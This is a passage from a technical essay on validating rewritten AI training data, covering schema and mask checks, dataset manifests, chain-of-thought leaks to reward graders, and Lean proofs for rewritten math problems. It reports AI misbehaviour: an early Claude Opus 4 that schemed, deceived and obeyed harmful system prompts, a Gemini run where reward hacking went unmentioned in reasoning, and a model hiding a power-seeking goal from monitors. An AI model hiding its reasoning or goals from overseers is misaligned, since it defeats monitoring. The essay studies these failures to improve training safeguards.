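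Whether a change preserves what it should also depends on the model being trained. When Wang, Liu and colleagues reworded mathematics solutions to reduce forgetting, they aimed for wording close to what their own model would write, and a different model might need different wording. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait of its teacher model from data that shows no visible sign of the trait, mainly when the two share a base model. Testing the trained model on more examples like its training data won't necessarily reveal such effects. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes how such tests leave some of a model's behavior unexamined.

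Compiler researchers can reason from the start of a computation to its end. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) uses relational Hoare logic, a system for proving that if two programs start in related states, their results will be related too. Nobody has the equivalent for alignment data, which would be a proof that if R holds between the old and new records, the large language models trained on them will behave alike in some stated way.

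### Small changes add up

When transformations run in a chain, checking each step can be enough to verify the whole chain. Leroy proves that two verified compiler passes run in sequence make a verified compiler if the relation between input and output is transitive. This means that whenever the relation holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. Exact equivalence is transitive, and Mahmud and colleagues rely on this when they apply several rewrites to the same code, each of which should leave its behavior unchanged.

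Similarity is not transitive. In the following invented example, a language model paraphrases an instruction for a customer-service assistant five times, each time from the previous version.

| Version | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Original | Never tell a caller where another customer lives. |
| 1 | Do not tell a caller where another customer lives. |
| 2 | You should not tell a caller where another customer lives. |
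| 3 | You should avoid telling a caller where another customer lives. |
| 4 | As a rule, avoid telling a caller where another customer lives. |
| 5 | Usually avoid telling a caller where another customer lives. |

A reasonable judge could accept every step. But if a caller claims to be a customer's sister and says her request is urgent, the original instruction requires a refusal, while version 5 leaves room for an exception. Real rewrites can shift in strength like this even in one step. In *Feedback as an Interface* (2026), language models reworded feedback on translations. The rewrites usually kept the main point, but the severity and supporting detail could change. In a check of 12 rewrites into a negative tone, only 7 strictly preserved the original.

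Westbrook and Chaudhuri (2013), in *A Semantics for Approximate Program Transformations*, show how to keep track of such drift in programs. They write e₁ ≈ᵠ e₂ when two programs differ by at most q. Their distances obey the triangle inequality:

if e₁ ≈ᵠ e₂ and e₂ ≈ʳ e₃, then e₁ and e₃ differ by at most q + r.

Five steps with an error of at most 0.1 each can therefore produce a total error of up to 0.5, and an engineer can set a limit in advance. But a single number is often not enough, because the error can depend on the input. Replacing sin x with x is nearly exact at x = 0.1, where sin x is 0.0998, but far off at x = 3, where sin x is 0.14. Likewise, weakening "never" to "usually avoid" matters little in an instruction about exclamation marks but a great deal in one about home addresses.

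To use this method on text, a developer needs a way to measure how far apart two versions of a document are. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) wrote a separate measure for each of 52 kinds of document in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. The recipe measure treats 200 g and 0.2 kg of butter as identical but heavily penalizes a change from 200 g to 800 g. They asked 19 language models to make a substantial edit to a document and then, in a fresh session, to reverse it, which a perfect editor would do by recovering the original exactly.

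The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 96.8 out of 100 after one such round trip and 80.9 after ten. Three leading models of early 2026 lost an average of 25% of the content over ten round trips. Python code was the exception, and 17 of the 19 models returned it essentially intact. The score after one round trip was a poor predictor of the score after ten. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 began almost level, at 91.5 and 91.1, but finished at 48.3 and 64.1. Testing each step of a data pipeline once may therefore reveal little about how well the whole chain preserves the data. Newer models may well do better, and these edits were more demanding than a typical paraphrase.

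Protected properties that a program can compare exactly, such as numbers or labels, do not drift, because if each step leaves them unchanged, the last version matches the first. Sameness of meaning is also transitive in principle, but automated tests for it are not. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) groups answers by checking whether each one implies the other, and notes that the groups might depend on the order of the comparisons, although this rarely mattered in practice. The simplest protection is to compare every version with the original as well as the previous one. A judge would be much more likely to notice that "never" had become "usually avoid" if it saw the two side by side. The developer then needs an R for the whole chain that allows every change any step was meant to make.

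### When the source is the problem

Keeping the original after a failed check works for compiler optimizers and for the mathematics solutions of Wang and colleagues, because those originals were usable. But developers often transform a record because something is wrong with it. Suppose the recommended dose of a medicine has changed, and a language model updates 10,000 responses that mention it. If the validator cannot confirm that 300 of the updates changed only the dose, keeping the originals means training on 300 responses with the old dose.

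Rejections are also unlikely to be spread evenly across the dataset. When the developer of the alarm dataset shortens every response to two sentences, the longest and most careful responses are the hardest to shorten without losing something. A good validator will reject those rewrites most often, so the fallback restores many of the longest chosen responses. The length difference the developer wanted to remove then remains where it was greatest.

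Deleting the rejected records avoids this, but it filters out careful responses. Another option is to retry the change. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes a pipeline for translating test questions into Indian languages in which a judge scores each translation and marks the errors. A translation that scores below 98 goes back for correction and a second judgment. People review every translation that fails again and 20% of the corrected ones that pass.

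Some human review of the rewrites that pass is important, because repeated attempts give a fallible judge more chances to accept a bad one. If a judge accepts 5% of bad rewrites and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of five bad versions of a record is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

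## Which properties can an ordinary program check on every record?

A program can check parts of the requirement R without a judge because they don't require interpreting the text. For example, it can confirm that two strings match, that a field is present, or that the number of records is unchanged. These structural checks take little compute, so developers can run them on every record after every transformation. Three leading AI companies have trained models with faults that checks this simple could have exposed.

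### From messages to tokens

A schema lists the fields that a record must have and what each may contain. For a conversation, it might require a named speaker for every message, at least one message from the user, and a non-empty final message from the assistant. Without a schema, a program may fill a missing field with an empty string and continue.

Before training, a chat template joins the messages into one text, with markers showing where each message starts and who is speaking. A program can check this step by splitting the text back into messages and confirming that they match the original list character for character. If a user has pasted one of the markers into a question about chatbots, the split will produce an extra message and the check will fail. The template should also be identical to the one the finished model will use, and a program can check this by comparing the two files.

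The training program then splits the text into tokens and attaches a mask, a list of ones and zeros in which a one marks a token the model should learn to produce. A program can check the mask by turning the tokens marked 1 back into text and comparing the result with the assistant's messages. This catches a mask that is shifted by one message, which would train the model to imitate the user. The comparison should include the marker that ends each reply, because a model that never trains on that marker may not learn when to stop.

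This check is safest when run on the tokens used for training, after any cutoff. Many training programs cut off records above a certain length, so if a long response ends with a safety warning, the warning may be removed before training even though the file on disk is complete.

### Pairs, counts and copies

In a preference pair, both responses must answer the same prompt, and they must differ. If each response also has a permanent identifier, a program can confirm that a rewrite has not moved a response from "chosen" to "rejected" or into another pair. If a script sorted the chosen responses alphabetically and left the rejected ones in place, each column would still contain only sensible text, but nearly every pair would combine answers to unrelated prompts.

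Record counts should balance:

records in = records out + records deleted on purpose + records that failed

Suppose a rewriter receives 10,000 records, returns 9,640 and logs 300 deletions. Sixty records are unaccounted for, perhaps because the language model refused to rewrite them and the script skipped the refusals. They are only 0.6% of the dataset, but if all 60 came from the 80 records about self-harm, the dataset has lost three quarters of its examples on that subject. Counting records by category as well as overall would reveal this loss.

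Exact duplicates are easy to find. For near duplicates, a common method compares the sets of short word sequences in two texts, A and B, and computes their Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard similarity of two texts, J, is the number of word sequences they share divided by the number that appear in either. "Do not take the battery out and go back to sleep" contains nine three-word sequences, and "Take the battery out and go back to sleep" contains seven, all of them shared, so J is 7/9, or 0.78. A program that deletes one of any two texts with J above 0.75 would delete one of these, although they give opposite advice. A program can calculate J exactly, but J only measures shared wording, and a person has to decide how much of it makes two texts duplicates.

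Searches for test questions in training data work much the same way, usually with longer sequences. They find copied questions but miss translated or thoroughly reworded ones. Some publishers make the search easier by putting a canary string, a unique piece of random text, in each file that nobody should train on. A developer can then drop every document that contains the string. This works only if the publisher added the string and every later copy still contains it.

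Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that about 150,000 public transcripts without canary strings had entered the model's pretraining data, the text from which the base model learned. The transcripts came from published experiments in which a model plays an AI whose developer has ties to a fictional chicken company, Jones Foods. They were missing their system prompts, the opening instructions that explained the fiction, and an early version of Claude Opus 4 learned to invent them. In one test, researchers asked it how it was and started its reasoning in the transcripts' format. The reasoning it then produced included a reminder to put the interests of Jones Foods first.

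A schema that required a system prompt would have rejected those transcripts, but pretraining data is mostly plain text with no schema. Extra training on the experiment's prompts largely removed the behavior. Anthropic can no longer rely on tests related to that experiment for this model, and it now adds canary strings to the transcripts it releases.

### A list of what must be there

Every check so far needs a record to examine, or at least a count to compare. If a whole dataset never arrives, all the remaining records can pass. A manifest is a list of the datasets that a training run must contain. In this invented example, a program compares it with what the training program has loaded:

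| Dataset | Records required | Records loaded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | At least 400,000 | 412,306 | Pass |
| Mathematics | At least 250,000 | 251,940 | Pass |
| Harmful requests from users | At least 20,000 | 20,114 | Pass |
| Harmful system prompts | At least 5,000 | 0 | Stop the run |

The missing dataset would have made up less than 1% of the total, so checking only the total size would not reveal the problem. The program should also check each dataset's sampling weight, because training never draws on a dataset with a weight of zero, even if it is present.

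Anthropic made almost exactly this mistake with Claude Opus 4 when it left out the only fine-tuning dataset that included harmful system prompts. It discovered the omission while investigating early versions of the model, which often obeyed system prompts that asked for clearly harmful behavior. One version, told to act as a shopping assistant for illegal markets, searched a simulated market for weapons-grade nuclear material. When a system prompt asked for help selling sham medical products through an advice app, early versions complied in almost every case.

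Anthropic found the omission before releasing the model, but only after training and testing several versions. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had already tested an early version and advised against deploying it because it schemed and deceived at high rates. Anthropic attributes those results largely to the model's deference to harmful system prompts, and doesn't believe the omission was the only cause of that deference. After Anthropic restored the dataset and made several other changes to fine-tuning, the model very rarely complied with such prompts.

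A manifest would have stopped the run before training began if it had listed the dataset, so it shouldn't come from the same file that tells the training program what to load. Otherwise, deleting one line would remove both the dataset and the requirement to include it. A manifest also doesn't address the other causes, which had to be fixed for the final model too.

### Hashes, signatures and proofs of training

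A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string, called a hash. Changing one character gives a different hash, and for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. If a rewriter stores the hash of the source with each output, a validator can confirm that it is comparing the right two records. Without the stored hash, an error that shifts every record by one row would make the validator compare each output with its neighbor's source. When a developer finds a mistake in a source record, a program can also use the hash to find everything that later steps made from that record.

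Signed provenance adds a statement of how an output was produced, which might include the hashes of the source and the output, the version of the rewriting program, its instructions and the date. Whoever ran the step signs the statement with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key made this statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is true or that the rewrite was any good. A compiler certificate is much stronger because it contains a proof.

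Proof-of-training-data schemes try to verify that a finished model was trained on the stated data. The developer gives a verifier the training data in order, the training code with its random settings, and copies of the network saved at intervals during training. For some of those intervals, the verifier repeats the training from one saved copy and checks whether the result is close to the next saved copy. The verifier can't require an exact match because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips.

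If the results agree, the verifier has strong evidence that roughly this data produced this model. A small addition could still go undetected if its effect fell within the allowed difference or if it was made in an interval that nobody repeated. The evidence also doesn't show whether the data was right. Anthropic forgot to load one dataset when it trained an early version of Claude Opus 4, and the scheme could have confirmed that it trained on exactly the datasets it did load. In reinforcement learning, the verifier would also need the graders, and a faulty grader would produce the same faulty rewards when the training was repeated.

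### Graders that read the reasoning

Developers read a model's chain of thought, often with automated monitors, for signs of trouble such as a plan to cheat on a test. If the reward also depends on that reasoning, the model can score better by cheating without writing down the plan. Many developers therefore try to keep the reasoning away from graders during reinforcement learning.

In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) updated the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued to avoid training on the model's chain of thought. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that a technical error had let reward code read the chain of thought in about 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes (single attempts at a task) for a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. The error affected office tasks, tasks that involved operating a graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering tasks.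 It had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic checks its training environments (the tasks and their graders) before training begins, and it found and fixed many faults this way, but it missed this one.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes an earlier leak, caused by a separate error in the training of Opus 4.6. It exposed less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end. OpenAI disclosed a similar problem in May 2026, after building a system to detect such leaks and applying it to its past training runs.

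The critique also suggests a test. Take a finished attempt, change only the reasoning, and grade it again. Write G(x, c, y) for the grade of an attempt with task x, reasoning c and visible answer y. The requirement is

G(x, c, y) = G(x, c′, y)

for any other reasoning c′. It has the same form as secrecy in computer security, where changing a secret must not change what an outsider can observe.

If the grader is a simple program, the two grades must be identical. A language-model grader may give different grades to the same attempt, so the tester has to grade each version several times and look for a difference larger than that noise. Suppose the task is to write a sorting function and the visible answer is a working one. A grader scores it from 1 to 10, and repeated scores for the same attempt have a standard deviation of 0.8. These results are invented:

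| Reasoning in the attempt | Average of 20 grades |
|---|---|
| The original, which plans a merge sort | 7.1 |
| A neutral replacement, which plans a different sorting method | 7.0 |
| "I can't get this to work, so I'll hard-code the expected outputs." | 4.2 |

The standard error of the difference between two such averages is 0.8 × √(2/20), or about 0.25. The drop of 0.1 with the neutral replacement could easily be noise, but the drop of 2.9 is more than eleven times the standard error. This grader can evidently read the reasoning, but a tester who tried only the neutral replacement would have passed it. The replacements need to include content that would likely raise or lower the score if the grader could read it.

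Weak effects are much harder to rule out. With the same noise, a true difference of 0.1 would typically reach two standard errors only after about 500 grades of each version. A simpler check avoids the noise by putting a random string in the reasoning and searching for it in everything the grader receives. This check could miss a leak if another program summarizes the reasoning before it reaches the grader and drops the string, so it makes sense to run both checks. If a developer deliberately penalizes long reasoning, the replacement reasoning also has to be as long as the original.

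People can also read a random sample of what graders receive, and Redwood Research thinks that reading 100 inputs would probably have exposed the larger Anthropic error. If 8% of episodes leak, a random sample of 100 has a 99.98% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰) of containing at least one leak. If 0.01% leak, the chance is about 1%. Because the larger error was concentrated in a few kinds of task, running the replacement test on every environment before training starts would work better than sampling from the whole mixture. Redwood Research estimates that a fairly reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build, though it admits that it is speculating about Anthropic's internal setup.

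### Did the leaks do any harm?

A small training run at Google shows the kind of damage that developers worry about. A penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, features of the solutions associated with reward hacking (getting the reward without doing the task as intended) became 26% more common, while terms related to hacking became 61% less common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

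Such mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the reasoning exposed, so the penalty probably caused the change. The run was not part of any production model. The replacement test should have caught this fault before training, because the reward would have changed when an admission of a shortcut was added to the reasoning.

OpenAI argues that its own leak did little harm, and Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines the evidence. Letting the affected graders read the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on their scores. OpenAI's measure of monitorability (how well the reasoning reveals what a model is doing) stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of one affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and again found no effect on that measure. It did not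 repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, in which the leak affected 1.5% of attempts. OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately rewarded or penalized reasoning, and these did not produce the changes it was looking for. All but one of these experiments exposed more samples than the leak did in any released model.

Redwood Research mostly agrees, and estimates that the evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the leak would otherwise have caused. Its main reservation is that every measurement could have missed a narrow effect. Graders with access to the reasoning agreed with graders without it about as often as two graders without it agreed with each other when their instructions differed slightly. For example, if such differences in wording change 3% of the grades, an effect of the reasoning on 1% of grades would go undetected.

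The review then gives the example of a model that mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected attempts and gets a lower grade only for those. They would make up 1.5% × 0.1% of all attempts, or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal without losing it, and the monitorability score would not change because the rest of the reasoning would be unaffected. Such a small fraction may still matter because companies now run so much reinforcement learning that, by the review's estimate, even a tiny fraction of it could exceed the amount in most published experiments on this question.

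Redwood Research considers this sort of suppression unlikely and tentatively puts its probability at about 3%. That seems fair for a leak of this size. There is good evidence against a large, general effect on the reasoning, but it does little to rule out the loss of one rare and important kind of statement. The evidence also depends on trusting OpenAI. The company added information to its post after seeing the review's first version, but the review concludes that the case would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

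Anthropic does not know how much its own leak affected Mythos Preview. It thinks the leak plausibly had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing its thoughts down.

### Faults that leave the structure intact

Blocking every leak to graders would not remove all training pressure on the reasoning. A model rewarded for its visible answers can carry the same habits into its chain of thought, even if no grader ever reads that reasoning. Developers also fine-tune new models on transcripts from older ones, so a model can inherit reasoning that an earlier leak had already changed. Anthropic also says that filters that could read the chain of thought helped select some of the transcripts for fine-tuning Mythos Preview. Redwood Research suspects that indirect effects such as these matter more than the accidental leaks. The replacement test would miss these indirect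 effects because it checks only whether a grader's output depends on the reasoning.

A serious error within a single record can pass every check in this section. Rewriting the carbon monoxide alarm pair made its advice dangerous, but the pair still has all its fields, the right speakers, a correct mask and hashes that point to the right sources. A signature would only record who ran the rewrite.

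A wrong reference answer can pass too. If a rewrite of the earlier pen problem asks for fourteen pens instead of twelve and leaves the stored answer at 34, the answer field still matches the original. The correct answer is now 14 × 3 − 2, or 40, which a program can compute only by solving the new problem.

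## How can a rewritten mathematics problem be shown to be sound?

A rewritten problem is sound if it has one correct answer and the record stores that answer. In mathematics, a computer can check this rigorously if someone supplies a proof. DAPO-Math-17K and Big-Math, two well-known training sets, were built without such proofs. Their developers rewrote thousands of problems and relied mainly on language models to check the results. *What Should We Remove?* (2026) lists both sets among sixteen open collections of mathematics problems for reinforcement learning, all from widely used releases.

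### Rewriting problems for the grader

Developers often rewrite a problem because the grader can't handle its answer. Graders are programs that compare a model's answer with the reference answer, and they make basic mistakes. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) found that the reliability of widely used graders varies by 41 points, mostly because of how they treat spaces. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) reports that common graders have trouble recognizing (a + b)(b + c)(c + a) and (a + c)(c + b)(b + a) as the same expression, so its developers kept only problems with integer answers.

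*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) converted other answers into integers instead. A language model works out the form of the original answer, rewrites the problem to ask for an integer, and solves the new problem to get that integer. In the published example, the original problem asks for the smallest possible x, where x and y are real numbers with x² + y² − 22x − 16y + 113 = 0. The stored answer is 11 − 2√6. The rewritten problem adds that the answer has the form k − m√n, where k, m and n are integers, and asks for k + m + n. The new reference answer is 11 + 2 + 6 = 19.

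The original stored answer is wrong. Completing the squares gives

(x − 11)² + (y − 8)² = 72,

which is a circle of radius √72, or 6√2, so the smallest x is 11 − 6√2. The new reference answer is right only by luck, because 6 + 2 equals 2 + 6. The rewritten question also has more than one correct answer. Since 6√2 = 3√8 = √72, a model could correctly reply 11 + 3 + 8 = 22 or 11 + 1 + 72 = 84 and get no reward for either. Requiring that no square number above 1 divides n would have fixed this.

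The third step should have exposed the wrong answer, because the model was supposed to solve the new problem. In its printed working, the model just takes k, m and n from the stored answer and adds them, without using the equation. *DAPO* describes the format and quality of the rewrites as satisfactory "in most cases".

### From multiple choice to open questions

Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025), in *Big-Math*, wanted to use some of the 117,000 multiple-choice questions they had found in public datasets. Such questions suit reinforcement learning badly, because a model can guess the right option and get the reward for bad reasoning. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model, converted them in four steps:

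1. Extract the key information, and plan the conversion and the format of the new answer.
2. Rewrite the question without the options.
3. Judge the rewrite. It must not have a short list of possible answers, change, omit or add any information, leave the answer format unclear, or depend on the missing options.
4. Verify that everything the process should have produced is present, such as the answer format.

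After these steps, 88,983 questions remained. Albalak and colleagues then had Llama-3.1-8B attempt each one eight times and the 405B model three times. They kept a question if at least one attempt matched the stored answer, unless the smaller model was right every time, which suggested that the question was too easy. This left 48,698 questions, which their general filters reduced to 47,010.

An invented conversion shows why the solving test matters. The original question is "Which of these numbers leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 and a remainder of 1 when divided by 3?" The options are 12, 17, 22 and 27, and the correct answer is 22. Without the options, infinitely many numbers are correct, including 7, 22 and 37. A rewriter that notices this might ask for "the smallest positive number" with those remainders. The question now has exactly one answer, 7, but the record still stores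 22.

A judge might reject the word "smallest" as added information, or accept it as a sensible clarification. The solving test would probably catch the error, because any model that can do the problem will answer 7. None of the eleven attempts would match 22, so the question would be dropped.

The test is much weaker when the wrong stored answer is a common mistake. Suppose the new question asks how many posts a 30-meter fence needs, with a post every 3 meters and one at each end. The answer is 11, but the stored answer is 10, the number of gaps. If the models make that mistake in 10% of their attempts, the chance that at least one of eleven attempts matches the stored answer is 1 − 0.9¹¹, or about 69%. The question would then probably stay in the dataset, and training on it would reward the mistake.

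The test also removes good questions that are too hard for the two models. Albalak and colleagues say that when neither model matches the stored answer, it is hard to tell whether the models are wrong or the answer is.

### What Lean checks

Lean, the proof checker that Trivet used for compiler optimizations, is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Authors usually write a proof as a script of commands called tactics, such as "simplify both sides". Lean expands the script into a proof term, which spells out every step, and a small program called the kernel checks that term. Authors can also use Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that Lean has already checked. A finished proof is a certificate in the compiler engineers' sense, but the kernel checks it only against its formal statement and does not check whether that statement matches a question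 in English.

### A proof for every answer

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RePro*, used Lean to check rewritten problems. They wanted new test problems that a model could not have memorized, but developers could make reinforcement-learning tasks in the same way. One of their originals says that James pays $5 for 2 notebooks with 50 pages each, and asks for the cost per page in cents. It goes through five stages:

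1. **Rewriting.** Qwen3-Max, a large language model, changes the numbers and the story without solving the problem. A student now pays $16 for 4 sketchbooks with 80 sheets each, and the question asks for the cost per sheet in cents.
2. **Screening.** The same model rejects questions that are ambiguous, contradictory or unrealistic.
3. **Formalization.** A smaller model writes a Lean statement, which here says that (16 × 100) / (4 × 80) = 5. Lean confirms that the statement is well formed, and Qwen3-Max judges whether it matches the English.
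4. **Proof.** Another small model gets up to three attempts at a proof, and Lean checks each one.
5. **Answer.** A language model copies the answer from the proof without calculating anything. If the proof contains only "2 + 3", for example, the model may not report 5. A further check asks whether the copied value is what the question asked for.

RePro discards a rewrite that fails at any stage and tries again.

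Zhou and colleagues compared RePro with three earlier rewriting methods on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). "Produced" is the share of original problems for which a method delivered a rewrite.

| Method | GSM8K: correct answers | GSM8K: produced | MATH: correct answers | MATH: produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-Dataset | 87.1% | 100% | 80.0% | 100% |
| ITD | 89.1% | 100% | 81.2% | 100% |
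| VarBench | 95.1% | 99.6% | 87.4% | 58.8% |
| RePro | 100% | 88.3% | 100% | 59.2% |

Earlier methods produced enough wrong answers to concern anyone who trains on the rewritten problems. Auto-Dataset and ITD stored a wrong answer for about one in five MATH problems. VarBench has a language model write a program to compute each new answer, but about one in eight answers was still wrong.

RePro scores 100% partly by definition, because Zhou and colleagues count an answer as correct if it has passed through formalization, proof and matching. A human audit is better evidence. Auditors who saw only the problems and the stored answers found no errors in 600 randomly chosen RePro rewrites. Assuming they would have noticed every error, the true error rate is probably below about 0.5%. They also agreed with the automatic verdicts on all 1,800 rewrites from the other methods, which is surprising for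 questions like whether a problem is ambiguous.

RePro's drawback is that it fails on many of the harder problems. It produced a rewrite for 92.2% of the problems at the easiest of MATH's five levels but only 33.7% at the hardest. It produced none for 30 problems from AIME 2025, a harder competition. If a developer put equal numbers of problems from the five levels through RePro and trained on the rewrites, the hardest level would shrink from 20% of the dataset to about 10%. Zhou and colleagues avoided this imbalance by sampling more of the harder problems until they had about 200 rewrites per level.

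Most of this loss is probably due to the models, not the method. The formalizer and the prover each have 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and better provers and rewriters both raised the yield. More proof attempts also helped. On MATH, the share of problems with a usable rewrite rose from 50.2% with one attempt to 59.2% with three.

### The step that Lean can't check

A Lean statement can misrepresent a problem and still have a valid proof. Suppose a rewritten problem asks how many coaches a school needs for 90 pupils if each coach holds 40. The formalizer writes 90 / 40 = 2. Lean rounds down when dividing whole numbers, so this statement is true and easy to prove. The record then stores 2 as the answer, even though two coaches would leave ten pupils without seats.

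Leaving out a condition does similar damage. One RePro problem has two square plots with sides of 1,873 meters. One plot grows by y meters in each direction and the other shrinks by y meters. The task is to find the smallest y that makes their areas differ by at least the area of an original plot. The Lean statement has two conditions, that y = 1873/4 is large enough and that no smaller positive value is. Without the second condition, a proof could have shown that y = 500 is large enough, and 500 might have become the reference answer.

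To guard against such errors, RePro has a language model, Qwen3-Max, compare the English problem with the Lean statement three times, and all three verdicts must be "Consistent". The model's instructions warn about rounding, so it might well catch the coach problem. But the three verdicts come from one model at temperature zero, a setting at which it nearly always gives the same reply to the same prompt, so the second and third verdicts add little evidence. Zhou and colleagues say that this step is not formal verification.

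Replacing the step with a proof would be hard. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) defines autoformalization as the automatic translation of informal language into a formal one. Any such translation needs a criterion for whether it preserves the meaning, which is hard to specify because informal language is ambiguous.

Proving the answer also leaves some protected properties unchecked. RePro's rewriter is instructed to keep the difficulty and the solution method, but no later stage tests whether it did. If it turned a hard problem into an easy one, the proof would be shorter but would still succeed.

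### When do two formal statements say the same thing?

Developers who already have a trusted Lean version of the original problem can do better by formalizing the rewrite and having a program compare the two Lean statements. This works for paraphrases and translations, which should keep the problem the same, but not for RePro's rewrites, which change the numbers. Such comparisons also help train the models that write Lean statements. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026), in *SemantEq*, warn that a model trained with a comparison that accepts unfaithful statements will learn to produce them.

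The natural test is whether each statement implies the other. Unfortunately, any two true theorems pass it. Take the earlier pen problem and its faulty rewrite, each with its correct answer, as formal statements:

- P: 12 × 3 − 2 = 34
- Q: 14 × 3 − 2 = 40

A prover can prove "if P, then Q" by doing the arithmetic for Q, without using P. It can prove "if Q, then P" the same way. P and Q are therefore provably equivalent, although they are about different orders. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a more extreme example in *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements*. Fermat's Last Theorem now has a Lean proof, so Lean can confirm that it is equivalent to 1 + 1 = 2.

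Definitional equality is far stricter. Two statements are definitionally equal if Lean can reduce both to the same expression using only calculation and the unfolding of definitions. The statements 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 = 2 are definitionally equal, but x + y = z and y + x = z are not. A validator that used this test would reject most harmless rewordings.

Researchers compare these tests by precision, the share of accepted pairs that are equivalent, and recall, the share of equivalent pairs that the test accepts. *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)* (2025) reports that, on a small sample of undergraduate exercises, definitional equality accepted 3 of 49 correct translations, a recall of 6%.

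### BEq and BEq+

BEq, a method from 2025, is a compromise that limits how a proof may get from one statement to the other. It gives Lean the first statement as a theorem without proof, then looks for a proof of the second. It first searches the library automatically, then uses a language model restricted to eleven tactics. It then repeats this in the other direction. The limits should allow a proof that rewords a statement but not one that proves something new. In the *GTED* comparison, BEq accepted no incorrect translations and 8 of the 49 correct ones.

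When BEq rejects a pair, it is often unclear why. In *ITPEVAL*, Wu, George and Anandkumar (2026) applied a version of BEq to 322 Lean statements that language models had translated from other proof languages. All 322 were well formed, but only 174 (54%) passed. For the other 148, the translation may have changed the meaning, or the search may have failed to find a proof that exists.

Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024) introduced BEq+ in *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*. It replaces BEq's language model with a fixed list of proof strategies. One strategy matches the two conclusions and then tries to derive one statement's assumptions from the other's. They also released ProofNetVerif, a set of 3,752 pairs with human labels. BEq+ had a recall of 48.3% on that set, compared with 30.9% for a version that used only the library search.

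Even with limited tactics, an equivalence check can accept two different theorems because both are true. In one ProofNetVerif pair, the reference is the theorem that (a × b) × c = a × (b × c) in arithmetic with remainders, and the other statement is a different fact about the remainder of a product. BEq+ accepts the pair because its tactics can prove each statement without using the other. BEq and parts of BEq+ also check that the proof script names the assumed statement, but a script can name a statement without needing it.

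### SemantEq's allowed steps

SemantEq, which Li and colleagues published in October 2026, starts from a list of allowed steps. Two statements are equivalent if a chain of these steps leads from the first to the second and another chain leads back.

| Step | Simple example |
|---|---|
| Logical rearrangement | "A and B" becomes "B and A" |
| Rewriting with an equation or equivalence from the library | (1/90) × S becomes S/90 |
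| Change of variables | "x² ≥ 0 for every x" becomes "3² ≥ 0" |
| Structural weakening | "A and B" becomes "A" |

Rearrangement and library rewriting can be undone, but a change of variables or a weakening may lose information, so SemantEq requires a chain of steps in each direction. For example, "A and B" can be weakened to "A", but the reverse step is not normally possible. No step is supposed to prove anything new. The library rewrites are the weak point, because the definition assumes that Mathlib's equations and equivalences preserve meaning, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they don't always.

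One of their two programs, SemantEq-Eval, searches for chains without a language model. It then audits each proof it finds by reading the proof term, which shows every theorem the proof used and where. Among other things, the audit checks whether part of the goal could be proved without the assumed statement. If someone appends "and 2 + 2 = 4" to a theorem, the program rejects the longer version because "2 + 2 = 4" can be proved without the original theorem.

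Li and colleagues tested both methods on 1,303 ProofNetVerif pairs. They also assembled 100 non-equivalent pairs to probe for weaknesses.

| Method | Precision | Recall | False acceptances among the 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEq+ | 95.8% | 61.8% | 54 |
| SemantEq-Eval | 100% | 65.6% | 0 |

The 54 false acceptances overstate BEq+'s usual error rate, because the 100 pairs include all ten that it wrongly accepted in the ProofNetVerif test and fifty more that Li and colleagues built to exploit known kinds of failure. In the ProofNetVerif test itself, it accepted only those ten of 934 non-equivalent pairs, or about 1%.

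The recall figures also need some care because they depend on labels that Li and colleagues changed. They reviewed pairs labeled "equivalent" and relabeled 102 of them "non-equivalent", 88 of which they had reviewed because their own programs had not accepted them. With the original labels, recall falls to 51.4% for SemantEq-Eval and 48.8% for BEq+. SemantEq-Eval still ranks higher, but its lead is small with either set of labels. Li and colleagues also know of one false acceptance by SemantEq-Eval outside this test.

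### A stronger prover should not change the standard

Giving the search almost nine times as much computing time proved at most three more of the 407 pairs, because many of the missing proofs need steps that the search can't take. Li and colleagues therefore asked a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write the proofs. They used four prompts, 407 equivalent pairs and 104 non-equivalent ones.

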